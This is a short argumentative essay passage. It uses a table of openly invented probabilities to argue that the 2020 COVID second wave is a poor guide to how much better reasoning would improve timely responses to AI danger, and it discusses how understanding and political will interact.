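Suppose that both premises were true, and that people deciding about AI were exactly as weak-willed as ministers in the autumn of 2020. It still wouldn't follow that better reasoning would help little. A timely response requires decision-makers to understand the danger and then to act on what they understand. With invented numbers:

| | Autumn 2020 | AI |
|---|---|---|
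| Chance that decision-makers understand the danger in time | 90% | 20% |
| Chance that they then act in time | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of a timely response | 27% | 6% |
| The same, if they were certain to understand | 30% | 30% |
| The same, if they always acted on what they understood | 90% | 20% |

Perfect understanding would have added only 3 percentage points during the second wave in the autumn of 2020, because the evidence and advice were good and ministers already understood most of what they needed to know about the virus. For AI it would add 24 points, although the will to act is just as weak. The second wave is therefore a poor guide to how much better reasoning would help with AI, where informed people's estimates of the danger still differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

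The table also supports part of the sceptical argument. If people act on only 30% of the dangers they understand, no improvement in evidence or reasoning can raise the chance of a timely response to AI above 30%. Stronger will alone would raise it only to 20% in this example, because people can't act on a danger they don't see.

The table treats understanding and will as separate, but the tobacco case shows that they often aren't. A company that expects to lose money from regulation can both reduce understanding by spreading doubt and weaken will by lobbying. Understanding can also strengthen will, for example when voters grasp a danger and begin to punish ministers who ignore it. Past crises give no reliable way to estimate the size of either effect for AI.
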